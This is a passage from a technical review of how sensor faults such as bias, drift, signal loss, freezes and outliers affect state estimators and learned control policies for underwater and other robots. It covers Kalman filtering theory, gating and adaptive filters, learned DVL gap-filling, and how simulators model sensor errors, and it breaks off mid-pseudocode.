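The mixtures arise because a stationary accelerometer with a horizontal bias of one thousandth of g gives the same reading as a perfect one tilted by 0.06°. When the vehicle turns, the bias turns with it while the tilt error keeps its direction relative to the Earth, so the two can be told apart. With a depth sensor in place of the DVL, a stationary vehicle's readings determine only three of fifteen errors, all vertical.

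Klein and Diamant's equations omit the Earth's rotation, which a very good gyroscope can use to find north. They also include no DVL error except noise, so they do not show when a DVL bias becomes observable. Finding that bias normally requires an outside reference. According to *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* (2026), operators traditionally run the vehicle through set manoeuvres at the surface and compare the DVL's readings with satellite positioning.

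An observable bias may still take a long time to find. *Influence of Integration Schemes and Maneuvers on the Initial Alignment and Calibration* reports that orientation errors were easier to determine during zigzags, parallel survey lines and acceleration than at rest or when travelling straight at a steady speed. In simulations for *Spatiotemporal Calibration of Doppler Velocity Logs for Underwater Robots* (2025), the estimated angle between the DVL and the IMU was still wrong by about 1.56° after 100 seconds, whether the vehicle rotated much or little. Extending the low-rotation run to 2,000 seconds reduced the error substantially. A policy trained in ten-second episodes, like that of Roche and colleagues, would have little chance to learn to correct such an error. Many tasks also reward holding still, which provides the least information about the error.

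Training with an unobservable bias can still help slightly, because a policy can learn how much weight to give the sensor. If the vehicle's starting position and the sensor's bias both have a standard deviation of 1 m, half of the first reading is, on average, real displacement. A vehicle that moves by half the reading and stops has a typical error of 0.71 m, compared with 1 m if it continues until the reading is zero. The policy needs memory to do this, since otherwise it would respond to the remaining half of the reading as if it were new.

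### How many readings a state estimator can lose

For signal loss, the main theoretical result concerns the state estimator. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied a Kalman filter in which each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. In the simplest case, the filter tracks one quantity:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k), with a greater than 1.

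Such a quantity grows away from zero by itself, like the lean of a legged robot that has begun to fall. Each step without a reading multiplies the variance of the estimation error by a², and w adds a little more. A gap of n steps has a probability proportional to (1 − λ)ⁿ and multiplies the variance by a²ⁿ. The contribution of long gaps to the expected variance therefore stays finite only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, or

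λ > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.1, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.21, or about 0.17. An uncorrected error would double about every seven steps, and the filter needs roughly one reading in six. For a = 1.25, the threshold is 0.36. When Sinopoli and colleagues simulated that case, the error fell by about three orders of magnitude from just below the threshold to just above it.

A bounded error can still be large. Sinopoli and colleagues derive a lower limit on the expected squared error, which for a = 1.1 is 31 times the variance of w when 20% of readings arrive and 2.5 times when half do. Their filter also adjusts its gain after each gap. If it kept the gain that is best when no readings are lost, the threshold for a = 1.25 would rise from 0.36 to 0.45.

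For systems with several variables, the 2004 paper generally gives only upper and lower bounds on the threshold. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) calculates the exact threshold for a broad class of these systems.

The position-holding vehicle has a = 1, so its threshold is zero and its expected error stays bounded at any arrival rate above zero, although that error can become very large. The threshold therefore matters more for balancing robots than for a hovering underwater vehicle.

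The threshold also depends on how one measures error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the expected absolute error has a different threshold from the expected squared error. By the same reasoning as above, it is 1 − 1/a, or 9% for a = 1.1. Between 9% and the squared-error threshold of 17%, rare long gaps make the expected squared error infinite while the expected absolute error stays finite. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, use the probability that the filter's error variance stays below a chosen limit, which is probably more useful for planning a mission.

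The assumption that losses are independent fits acoustic sensors worst, because they tend to lose readings in runs. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value* extends the theory to losses that come in bursts. In the simple case, the probability that a gap continues for another step must be less than 1/a², which is 0.83 for a = 1.1. A sensor whose gaps continue with probability 0.9 would exceed the limit even if it delivered 90% of its readings overall.

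All of these results assume that the filter can identify which readings are missing. They therefore apply to announced signal loss but not to a freeze, in which the filter would process each repeated value as a new measurement.

### The largest change a policy tolerates

Kalman filter theory assumes linear motion and has little bearing on a policy that makes discrete decisions. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a finished policy and calculate how far the sensor may depart from its model before performance becomes unacceptable. They call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem.

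A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of decisions under incomplete information. In this work it has a finite number of states, actions and observations. A table Z gives the probability of each observation o after an action a has led to a state s′. The policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines the next node. If V is the policy's expected total reward and Δ the largest acceptable loss, the problem is to find the largest δ for which

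V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ

for every table Z′ whose entries differ from those of the original table Z₀ by at most δ.

There are two variants. In the fixed variant, which Kraske and colleagues call "sticky", one altered table applies throughout the run, as with a constant bias. In the history-dependent or "non-sticky" variant, the table can also change with past actions and observations, so it can represent drift and freezes. Because this variant permits more kinds of error, the tolerance it yields is never larger than the fixed variant's.

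The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, works as follows:

1. Calculate the policy's value with the original table.
2. Choose a δ halfway between the largest value known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe.
3. Find the altered table within δ that reduces the policy's value most.
4. If the loss is acceptable, treat δ as safe. Otherwise, treat it as unsafe.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the two values are close enough.

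This halving works because a larger δ can never improve the worst case. Finding the worst table is the slow part. In the history-dependent variant, Kraske and colleagues prove that the table need only vary with the controller's memory node, not with its whole history, and the computing time then grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In the fixed variant, one changed probability affects many parts of the calculation, and the time can grow exponentially.

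The tolerances varied widely between problems. In a standard test in which an agent listens before choosing between two doors, one hiding a tiger, δ could be no more than 0.003 if the loss of value was to stay within 5%. In a task in which a rover samples rocks, δ could be as high as 0.14 for the same limit on loss, and no change in the observations could reduce the value by more than 35%.

In another example, a rover examines sand before choosing between a short corridor and a longer, safe route. Its controller checks the sand's texture at two memory nodes. At one node, mistaking angular sand for smooth sends the rover into a trap, while at the other the same mistake keeps it out. A fixed error therefore harms the rover at one node and helps it at the other, but a history-dependent error can harm it at both. With a 10% loss, the tolerance was 0.108 in the fixed variant and 0.101 in the history-dependent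 one.

The history-dependent calculation handled a rock-sampling problem with 16,385 states in about 31 minutes. The fixed calculation took about three and a half hours for 6,273 states, and ran out of memory on a version of the tiger problem with only 14 states but more uncertain probabilities.

These guarantees require an exact model of how actions change the state, and the limit applies to the average reward, so a single run can go much worse. Any observation with a probability of zero in the original table must also keep that probability, so the guarantees do not cover outliers or missing readings if the model leaves them out. A freeze is formally covered if the frozen value was possible, but it raises that value's probability to 1, so δ would have to be at least 0.9 if the original probability was 0.1.

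The meaning of δ also depends on how finely the model divides the sensor's range. Suppose a reading has Gaussian noise and the model sorts it into cells one standard deviation wide. A bias of one standard deviation then changes the probability of some cells by 0.18. With cells a tenth as wide, the same bias changes no cell's probability by more than about 0.02. A tolerance of δ = 0.1 would exclude this bias in the first model and include it in the second, so tolerances are comparable only between models with the same cells.

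### Where neural networks depart from linear theory

For small errors, a neural-network policy often behaves like a constant gain g. An engineer can measure this local gain by changing one input slightly and recording how much the command changes. If the gain stays roughly constant over the range of the error, the results for the position-holding vehicle apply approximately.

The local gain can be high. In the example, a gain of 1.5 would still be stable but would turn white noise of s into a position error of 1.7 s. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) describes this problem for a cart that balances a pole. The controller must respond strongly to small changes in the pole's angle, so it also amplifies sensor noise and can quickly destabilize the system. In their experiments, filtering the readings helped, and it helped significantly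 more when the training algorithm took the filter into account than when the filter was added to a finished policy. Their method assumes independent Gaussian noise, so it does not address bias.

Larger errors can take a network outside the range where a single gain describes its response. This sometimes helps, because thrusters have a maximum force and a network's output is usually limited too. A 200 m outlier in acoustic positioning would make the linear controller move the vehicle 20 m in one step, but these limits can reduce that movement. Limited thrust can also prevent recovery if a fault carries the vehicle into a current too strong for its thrusters to overcome.

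Nonlinearity can also turn zero-mean noise into a steady offset in the vehicle's average position, which never happens with a linear controller. Suppose a policy responds to positive readings with a gain of 0.1 and to negative ones with a gain of 0.05. White noise with standard deviation s then makes the vehicle settle, on average, a little over a quarter of s to the negative side of its target.

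A network may also switch abruptly between behaviours, for example from approaching a target to turning towards its final heading. A small bias near the switching point could then have a much larger effect than the local gain suggests. If the network is recurrent, an outlier can remain in its memory after the readings return to normal, so the network may not recover steadily as in the linear example. Training does not directly constrain the command for inputs that never occurred in training, such as one value repeated for a long time.

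## Filters and fault detectors tested on recorded data

Many policies, including that of Roche and colleagues, receive a state estimator's output instead of raw readings. The estimator removes some sensor faults and passes others to the policy in a form that is harder to recognize.

### What a filter does to each fault

The forward-speed filter described earlier predicts speed with the accelerometer and corrects the prediction with the Doppler velocity log (DVL). In that example, the standard deviation was 0.03 m/s for the prediction and 0.02 m/s for the DVL's noise, and the gain K was 0.69. Suppose the DVL delivers one reading a second and these values hold for every reading.

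Even with a healthy DVL, the error in the speed estimate is correlated over time. Each correction leaves a fraction 1 − K of the previous error, so the error follows a Gauss-Markov process with φ = 1 − K. Here φ is 0.31, but it would be 0.9 for a filter with a better accelerometer and a gain K of 0.1. A simulator that models the estimate as the true speed plus white noise omits this correlation.

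When DVL readings are lost, the policy receives a drifting speed estimate because the filter continues with the accelerometer alone. An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 1 mg changes the estimated speed by about 0.01 m/s every second, which produces an error of 0.29 m/s after 30 seconds. The filter's calculated variance P also grows during the outage, so the filter applies a gain of 0.98 to the first new reading and the estimate jumps back almost completely. A policy trained without such jumps may react as if the vehicle had suddenly changed speed.

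If the filter accepts an outlier of 2 m/s, the speed estimate jumps by 1.38 m/s. The error then falls to 0.43 m/s after one more reading and 0.13 m/s after two. With a gain of 0.1, the jump would be 0.2 m/s but would take 22 seconds to shrink to a tenth of its size. The position computed from the estimated speed ends up wrong by 2 m in both cases, because the smaller error lasts longer. If the filter rejects the outlier, no trace of it reaches the policy.

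A Doppler velocity log (DVL) bias of 0.05 m/s passes almost entirely into the estimate within three readings. The bias does not change the filter's covariance P, which depends on the assumed noise levels, not the readings. The filter therefore still gives its estimate a standard deviation of 0.017 m/s when the actual error is three times as large.

A frozen DVL can keep the speed estimate from following an acceleration that the accelerometer measures correctly. If the vehicle speeds up by 0.05 m/s every second, the accelerometer raises the estimate by that amount, but the frozen reading pulls it back towards the frozen value. The estimate never rises more than about 0.07 m/s above that value, however fast the vehicle is going.

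### Innovation gating

Most protection against bad readings uses the innovation, the difference between a reading and its predicted value. Innovation gating discards a reading whose innovation is too large to be ordinary noise:

1. Predict the reading and calculate the variance of the innovation, S = P + R.
2. When the reading arrives, calculate the innovation r.
3. Calculate q = r²/S.
4. If q exceeds a threshold, skip the correction and keep the prediction.

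If the filter's model is right and its errors are Gaussian, q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so 6.63 is a possible threshold. In the example, S is 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0013, and the predicted speed is 1.00 m/s.

| DVL reading | Innovation | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 2.8 | Accepted |
| 1.09 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 6.2 | Accepted |
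| 1.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 31 | Rejected |
| 3.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 3,077 | Rejected |

The gate accepts any reading within 0.093 m/s of the prediction. It also discards about 36 good readings an hour, and a lower threshold would discard more.

For several velocity components, r is a vector, S is a matrix, and q becomes rᵀS⁻¹r. The 1% threshold rises to 9.21 for two components and 11.34 for three. In *Adaptive Navigation Algorithm with Deep Learning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, Ma, Mu and He (2021) apply this test to the forward and sideways velocities from a DVL. They describe it as suitable for "mutant" faults, apparently meaning sudden ones.

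### Slow drift and locked-out readings

The gate compares each reading with a prediction based partly on earlier readings, so if the DVL drifts slowly, the prediction drifts with it. For a drift of d per reading, the average innovation settles at d/K. A drift of 0.001 m/s per second produces an average innovation of 0.0014 m/s, far below the limit of 0.093 m/s. After ten minutes, the speed is wrong by 0.6 m/s and the position by about 180 m, but the gate has rejected no more readings than usual.

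Averaging the innovations helps little in this case. Their standard deviation is 0.036 m/s, so it would take about 5,600 readings, or an hour and a half, for an average of 0.0014 m/s to differ from zero by three standard errors. By then the speed error would be 5.6 m/s, and a simple check against the vehicle's top speed would have caught the fault. A filter that tracks accelerometer bias can also treat this DVL drift as an accelerometer bias of 0.1 mg, which makes the innovations even smaller.

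A gate can also reject good readings. Suppose the DVL drifts for five minutes, until the estimate is wrong by 0.3 m/s, and then recovers. The first correct reading differs from the prediction by 0.3 m/s, which gives a q of 69, so the filter rejects it. Every rejection lets P grow, which widens the gate, and after about 20 seconds the filter accepts a correct reading again. If an engineer had set the filter's expected accelerometer error per second to a tenth of its value, the gate would widen much more slowly. The filter would reject correct readings for more than twenty minutes, and its position error would grow by several hundred metres.

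The same widening eventually makes the gate accept a persistent fault. If the DVL suddenly acquires a bias of 0.8 m/s, the gate rejects its readings at first, but after a little over two minutes it is wide enough to accept them, even if the accelerometer's predictions stay exactly right. Because the gain is then close to 1, the estimate jumps almost all the way to the wrong speed. Gating therefore works best against brief faults. For a lasting one, the vehicle needs another source of velocity or position before the gate accepts the biased readings.

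A drift detector needs a reference that the faulty sensor does not affect. Hashemi and Shami (2021), in *New fault detection and fault-tolerant scheme for Doppler velocity logger outage*, detect faults in a Doppler velocity logger (DVL) using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that learns to predict a quantity from examples. When a fault is detected, a second learned model supplies a substitute velocity. They report rapid detection of both gradual and abrupt faults in laboratory runs on data from a test setup. A more accurate reference lets such a detector find slower drift, but a reference that comes from inertial sensors also drifts.

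### Filters that adjust their own noise levels

A gate either uses a reading fully or discards it. An adaptive filter instead changes R, the noise variance it assumes for the sensor, so that a sensor with large innovations gradually loses influence. The Sage-Husa filter, which dates from 1969, uses the rule

R ← (1 − d) R + d (r² − P).

For a healthy sensor, r² averages P + R, so r² − P averages R and the update leaves R unchanged on average. The factor d sets how quickly the filter discounts old data. In the speed example, a single innovation of 0.2 m/s nearly doubles R when d is 0.01 and multiplies it by almost six when d is 0.05. A large d makes the filter respond quickly to a failing sensor, but it also raises R too much after an isolated outlier.

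The rule responds in the same way to a large innovation whether the cause is a bad reading or a bad prediction. If the prediction is wrong, raising R gives it more weight, which is a milder form of the lock-out. This filter also misses slow drift, because the drift hardly changes the innovations.

Researchers usually test such methods by running the estimator on readings from a finished mission, corrupting or deleting some of them first if necessary. Ma and colleagues replayed four runs of 224–751 m by Sailfish, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that stayed on the surface so that GPS could provide the reference track. Their method combines a chi-square gate with an adaptive filter and a recurrent neural network that estimates the vehicle's displacement from its sensor readings. In one run, where the DVL data contained a real jump, the root-mean-square position error was 33.7 m for a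 standard extended Kalman filter and 13.2 m for the combined method.

This result is weak evidence about the gate, because Ma and colleagues added all three parts at once. The network alone had an error of only 10.8 m on the same run. It also did best on two of the other runs, but was worse than the standard filter on the longest, where the sensors were more accurate. Ma and colleagues consider heading error the main limit on their vehicle's accuracy. This error comes from magnetic interference and does not behave like white noise, and a gate on the DVL does not correct it.

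*Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (Majewski and Żugaj, 2026) uses a recurrent network to set d in a filter for drones. At every step, the network outputs a separate value of d for each noise level in the filter. Its inputs include r/√S, the ratio that a gate squares, so it can work with sensors of different units and accuracy. Majewski and Żugaj trained the network by running the whole filter over sequences of readings and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the final estimation error.

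Their broadest comparison is a simulation without a vehicle. They trained the filter on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, and tested it on the Rössler system, which is also chaotic, with more noise and different measurements. Its average error was 0.49, compared with 1.17 for the best of seven other filters. A network that calculated the Kalman gain directly, without the usual variance formulas, did about as well as the standard filter on the Lorenz system but had an error of 29.8 on the Rössler system. This suggests that keeping the filter's structure helps a learned method handle unfamiliar motion, although chaotic equations differ greatly from a vehicle with a failing sensor.

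Majewski and Żugaj obtained their flight results by replaying recorded data. They trained on about six and a half minutes of flight by a small quadrotor and tested on three circular flights of ten seconds each. A motion-capture system had recorded the drone's position very precisely, and they added noise and outliers to imitate a poorer sensor. The table gives the average position errors.

| Condition | Standard filter | Best ordinary Sage-Husa filter | Learned Sage-Husa filter |
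|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise throughout | 0.54 m | 0.53 m | 0.09 m |
| Noise variance doubled for 2 seconds | 0.68 m | 0.64 m | 0.13 m |
| No position readings for 2 seconds | 3.24 m | 2.39 m | 0.46 m |

Part of the learned filter's advantage probably comes from the noise settings. All the filters started with an assumed position noise of about 0.22 m, while the added noise had a standard deviation of up to 1 m, plus larger outliers. The learned filter had been trained on data with this noise. The comparison did not include a standard filter set to the correct noise level, which would have been a stronger baseline. The filters also did not have to detect the outage, because the test switched them all to a different motion model, based on motor commands, when the position readings stopped.

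### A language model that changes the filter's settings

*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a large language model to adjust to faults. Ordinary controllers normally steer the vehicle. When LASSA detects a problem, it sends the vehicle's state and mission to the language model, which proposes a new route or new settings, and a separate program checks that the proposal is physically feasible. In lake trials, a 45 kg vehicle with its lower rudder removed completed its mission after the model proposed a wider turn and a lower speed.

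Chen and colleagues tested the DVL fault only in simulation. A Kalman filter combined DVL and GPS readings every two seconds, and after 30 seconds they added noise and a constant sideways bias of 0.8 m/s to the DVL readings. The language model then multiplied the assumed variance of the DVL by 20, that of the GPS by 0.5, and the expected variation in velocity by 8. The largest sideways error was about 0.8 m, compared with about 3.3 m with fixed settings.

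The position estimate recovered because GPS was still available. A submerged vehicle that gave its DVL less weight in the same way would have to rely on its inertial sensors and start to drift. The language model was compared only with a filter with fixed settings, so the results do not show whether it does better than a gate or an ordinary adaptive filter, both of which need far less computing.

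It is also unclear how LASSA detected the fault. Its general alarm responds to a reported rudder failure or to a large deviation from the planned path or heading, calculated from the estimated state. In the two other simulated scenarios the path threshold was 10 m, which an estimation error of 3.3 m would not reach by itself. Choosing new variances is fairly easy once the system has identified the DVL as faulty, but with a silent bias, identifying the faulty sensor is usually harder.

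### Learned replacements for missing readings

When the DVL gives no velocity, a vehicle can use a predicted one instead. Cohen and Klein trained a small neural network to estimate the readings of two or three missing beams from earlier readings and from the beams still working. They trained it on three and a half hours of recordings from the AUV Snapir, then tested it on two other missions by removing beams for 30 seconds. The recordings contained only complete velocities, so they calculated the beam readings from these and added errors.

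Yampolsky, Cohen and Klein (2025), in *Transformer-Based Robust Underwater Inertial Navigation in Prolonged Doppler Velocity Log Outages*, studied complete DVL outages of 30, 40 and 50 seconds on the same vehicle. Their transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input matter to one another, predicts a velocity from the last three DVL readings and four seconds of inertial data. They trained it on eleven missions and tested it on two more, M12 and M13, with five random starting times for each outage length. The table gives the root-mean-square velocity errors from both studies in m/s. The "average" column shows the errors when the mean of earlier beam readings replaces the missing ones.

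| Source | Mission | Missing | Inertial sensors alone | Average | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Klein | Trajectory 1 | 2 beams, 30 s | 8.62 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Cohen and Klein | Trajectory 2 | 2 beams, 30 s | 12.01 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Cohen and Klein | Trajectory 1 | 3 beams, 30 s | 9.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Cohen and Klein | Trajectory 2 | 3 beams, 30 s | 11.23 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Yampolsky and colleagues | M12 | All, 30 s | 1.68 | – | 0.95 |
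| Yampolsky and colleagues | M12 | All, 50 s | 4.57 | – | 1.13 |
| Yampolsky and colleagues | M13 | All, 30 s | 1.01 | – | 0.88 |
| Yampolsky and colleagues | M13 | All, 50 s | 2.25 | – | 1.03 |

Cohen and Klein report an average improvement of about 96% over the standard filters, but those filters performed suspiciously badly. If the speed error grew steadily for 30 seconds, a root-mean-square error of 8.62 m/s would require an acceleration error of about 51 mg. That is more than InvenSense allows for its smartphone-grade chip, whereas Snapir carries a high-end inertial system. A year later, Yampolsky and colleagues added white noise to the same vehicle's inertial readings, and the inertial sensors alone still had errors of only 1.0–1.7 m/s over outages of the same length. The comparison with the simple average is more informative, and the network improved on that average by about 10–17%.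 Cohen and Klein explain that averaging works well because the vehicle rarely changed its motion.

The transformer's errors hardly grow between 30 and 50 seconds, so its advantage increases with the length of the outage. For outages much shorter than 30 seconds, the inertial sensors alone would probably do better, at least on M13. An error of about 1 m/s is also large for a controller. The DVL's standard deviation is 0.02 m/s, and with a 1 m/s error, a vehicle estimated to be cruising at 1.5 m/s could be moving at 0.5 or 2.5 m/s. Yampolsky and colleagues did not compare the transformer with holding the last DVL velocity.

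Both methods pass the predicted readings to the Kalman filter as if the DVL had produced them. Cohen and Klein acknowledge that predicted beams should have a different variance and that their errors are correlated, but they ignore both for simplicity. As a result, the filter's calculated uncertainty stays almost constant during the gap, when it should grow. Gap-filling can therefore turn an announced fault into a silent one. A policy that received the filter's uncertainty as an input would get no warning of the gap unless the program also marked the readings as predictions.

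*DVL-DeepONet* adds a physical constraint during training by converting each predicted velocity back into beam speeds and penalizing disagreement with the DVL's geometry. The paper reports an average improvement of 40% over other methods on about 10 km of recorded travel. The constraint cannot supply the missing information, so with only two beams left the network has to rely on recent motion and patterns in its training data.

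In *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026) predict velocity without recent DVL readings. They use inertial readings, depth, thruster commands, and the voltage and current of the vehicle's electrical system as inputs to three networks, one per direction, each with fewer than 500 parameters. On three datasets from missions not used for training, the average position error was lower than with DVL-aided dead reckoning, which is surprising because the networks learned from DVL readings. The size of the improvement depended on the ocean current, which the networks' inputs do not measure. A vehicle that drifts sideways with the water at constant speed can have the same accelerations and thruster commands as one in still water, so a change in the ocean current would act as an unmodelled bias.

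Calibrating a working DVL, usually before the mission starts, can reduce its bias. *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* reports velocity estimates up to 35% better on recorded data without satellite positioning. If calibration removes most of the bias, the filter passes less of it on to the policy.

### What replay leaves out

In a replay, a better or worse estimate changes the computed track but not the path the vehicle took. Suppose a policy holds the estimated speed at 1.5 m/s and the DVL reads 0.05 m/s too high. In a replay, the estimate is wrong by 0.05 m/s and the recorded speed does not change. On a real vehicle, the policy would slow the vehicle until the estimate returned to 1.5 m/s, so the logged estimate would look normal while the vehicle travelled at 1.45 m/s.

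Feedback can also change how long a fault lasts. In a replay, the researcher chooses how long the outage lasts, but at sea this can depend on how the vehicle moves. If a wrong velocity estimate makes a policy pitch the vehicle steeply, the DVL may lose more beams and the estimate may get worse. A policy that levelled out or descended towards the seabed might end the outage early.

Learned replacements also rely on patterns in how the recorded vehicle moved. Averaging past beams works when the vehicle holds its course, but a policy that turns sharply in response to an error would break that pattern. The networks of Zhou and colleagues take thruster commands as input, so a new policy that used the thrusters differently could make them less accurate. The policy's commands would also affect the velocity estimate directly, as well as through the vehicle's motion, creating a second feedback loop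 that no recording contains.

The scores in these studies don't capture everything that matters to a controller. A steady error of 0.3 m/s and a brief jump of several metres per second can give the same root-mean-square error, but the steady error may only shift the vehicle's speed, while the jump could saturate the thrusters. Even the test with a simulated DVL fault in LASSA has this limitation, since both filters processed identical fault traces and the result is apparently an estimation error. Majewski and Żugaj leave closed-loop tests on hardware to future work. Such tests are possible, since the racing drone Swift flew with a learned policy and a filter that corrected drift in its position estimate.

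## How published training setups model sensor errors

A policy can learn to handle a sensor fault in training only if the simulator produces one. Five recent studies describe their simulated sensor readings in enough detail to check whether the readings include faults. This sample shows what some researchers do, but not how common each practice is.

### Five recent setups

Roche and colleagues describe no error in the readings that their underwater policy received during training. They varied only the vehicle's volume, by up to 1%, and the offset between its centres of mass and buoyancy, by up to 1 cm, and doubled both ranges for the test with extra weight. The policy was therefore first exposed to sensor error in the sea, where the same inputs came from the vehicle's Kalman filter, which also used sightings of visual markers on the seabed.

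In *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots*, Hamamatsu, Remmas and colleagues (2025) trained policies that bring a robot to the surface when some of its actuators have failed. At the start of each episode, the simulator disables a random set of actuators, up to seven of the eight thrusters on one robot, and the policy is not given any information about which ones. The policy takes vertical velocity, orientation and rotation rate as input, and they describe no faults in those readings. The same method would work for sensor faults with little change.

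Two studies of surface vessels do add sensor noise. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* uses Gaussian noise, with the sizes listed in the table below. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) adds sensor errors of ±3 cm in position and ±0.025 radians (1.4°) in orientation when training a vessel to catch floating waste.

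*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest errors, in a simulated drone. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to position and velocity, presumably 1 mm and 1 mm/s. The velocity noise of a Doppler velocity log (DVL) is about twenty times that.

| Setup | Error in the readings | Correlation over time | Past information in the observation |
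|---|---|---|---|
| Roche and colleagues, underwater | None described | – | None |
| Hamamatsu and colleagues, underwater | None described | – | Recurrent memory |
| *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, surface | Gaussian: 2.5 cm, 0.01 m/s, 0.02 m/s², 1° | None described | Five past commands |
| Batista and colleagues, surface | ±3 cm, ±1.4° | None described | Last command |
| Lagos Suarez and colleagues, drone | Gaussian: 0.001 for position and velocity, 0.002 for orientation and rotation rate | None described | Last command |

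None of the five descriptions includes sensor bias, drift, signal loss, freezing or outliers. This is a reasonable simplification for the surface vessels. The vessel of Batista and colleagues carries a satellite receiver accurate to 2 cm in position and 0.5° in heading, so its errors stay small and do not accumulate. A submerged vehicle has no such reference, and its compass may have a constant bias that white noise does not represent.

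Simulated noise can also be too easy to remove within a single time step. In the station-keeping task of *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, the policy receives its distance from the target and the forward and sideways parts of that distance. A real position error would change all three values consistently. If the simulator draws separate noise for each input, as the description suggests, the values will be slightly inconsistent, and the policy can combine them to reduce the error. Adding the error to the simulated position, then calculating all three values from it, would avoid this.

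The same study models its wind more realistically than its sensors. Wind speed and direction follow an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time form of Gauss-Markov drift. If its parameters apply to each physics step of 1/120 second, wind speeds 3.3 seconds apart have a correlation of about a third. The same few lines of code could add drift to a simulated compass.

Some researchers outside this sample go further. Yao and colleagues simulate bursts in which the camera loses its target, and the developers of the racing drone Swift fitted an error model to recorded flights.

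### What common simulators offer

The choice of which errors to model may partly reflect what the software provides. Both *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* and Batista and colleagues trained their policies in Isaac Lab, which runs many simulated robots in parallel. Its noise module (*Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg*) provides a constant offset, uniform noise, Gaussian noise and a bias redrawn at every reset, but no ready-made drift, signal loss, freeze or outlier.

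Researchers can add sensor drift and frozen readings in Isaac Lab, but a basic noise function receives only the current readings and its settings. Both faults also depend on earlier steps, so they require a noise model that stores a value between steps, as the built-in bias model does.

| Simulator | Ready-made sensor errors | Default or first step |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | Constant offset, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, bias per episode | User chooses a noise type |
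| HoloOcean | Gaussian noise, IMU bias, acoustic delay and range limit | Noise set to zero |
| Stonefish | Noise, yaw drift, limited range, on/off switch | User enables the noise |
| Gazebo | Gaussian noise, rounding, bias | User chooses a noise type |
| MVSim | White noise, random-walk bias | White noise only |

In the underwater simulator HoloOcean, the Doppler velocity log (DVL), depth sensor and satellite receiver have zero noise unless the user sets it, according to HoloOcean's *Sensors*. HoloOcean's older documentation gives the same default for the inertial measurement unit (IMU). HoloOcean's *Doppler Velocity Log (DVL)* gives an example with noise of 0.026 m/s on each beam.

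HoloOcean's ready-made *PierHarbor-Torpedo* scenario turns on noise for several sensors and bias for the IMU. The simulated IMU also returns the true bias as a separate output. Passing the whole IMU output to the policy would give it information that no real sensor provides.

Some of HoloOcean's signal losses depend on where the vehicle is. By default, the satellite receiver stops working below a depth of 2 m. Acoustic messages arrive after a realistic travel time, and the user can add a maximum distance or require a clear line of sight. A policy trained with these rules could learn to move to where a signal returns, which it couldn't learn from random losses.

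Grimaldi and colleagues added their richer IMU model to Stonefish, a simulator whose documentation describes sensor noise as an option the user enables. Stonefish's older IMU model has noise for each axis, limits on the measured range, and a steady drift in yaw. The example drift rate is 0.001, which would be about 206° per hour if the unit is radians per second. A separate program can switch a sensor on and off through a Stonefish service, which could imitate signal loss.

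Gazebo, a general robot simulator, offers Gaussian noise with or without rounding to a fixed precision. The older Gazebo 11 can also add a bias. The documentation for MVSim, a ground-vehicle simulator, gives the standard IMU equation with white noise and a random-walk bias. The size of the random walk is zero by default, so the default settings add white noise but no drift.

*Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development* (Aldhaheri, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Gaussian noise as a common way to simulate disturbances and recommends Gauss-Markov errors as more realistic. Its printed equation for the change in the error contains the term −1/τ, where the standard model has −n/τ, with n as the current error and τ as the correlation time. Without n, the error falls steadily without limit instead of decaying toward zero, so anyone who copied the equation into a simulator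 would get a linear drift plus a random walk.

### Writing faults into the simulator

Each of the richer error models takes only a few lines of pseudocode. Below, x is the true value, y is the reading, `normal(s)` draws a Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation s, and `chance(p)` is true with probability p.

For a bias that lasts one episode, the simulator draws the error once and keeps it:

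```
start of episode:
    b = normal(s_b)
each step:
    y = x + b + normal(s)
```

For Gauss-Markov drift, it changes the bias a little at each step:

```
start of episode:
    b = normal(s_b)
each step:
    b = phi * b + sqrt(1 - phi^2) * normal(s_b)
    y = x + b + normal(s)
```

The first line of the drift model, which sets the starting value of b, matters when episodes are short. With a correlation time of five minutes and an episode of ten seconds, if b started at zero, its standard deviation would reach only a quarter of s_b by the end of the episode, and the policy would never be trained on the sensor's typical error. For a random walk, the update becomes `b = b + normal(s_w)`, and the starting value represents the drift that accumulated before the episode.

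Signal loss in bursts needs a process with two states, working and lost. This version holds the last reading during a loss:

```
start of episode:
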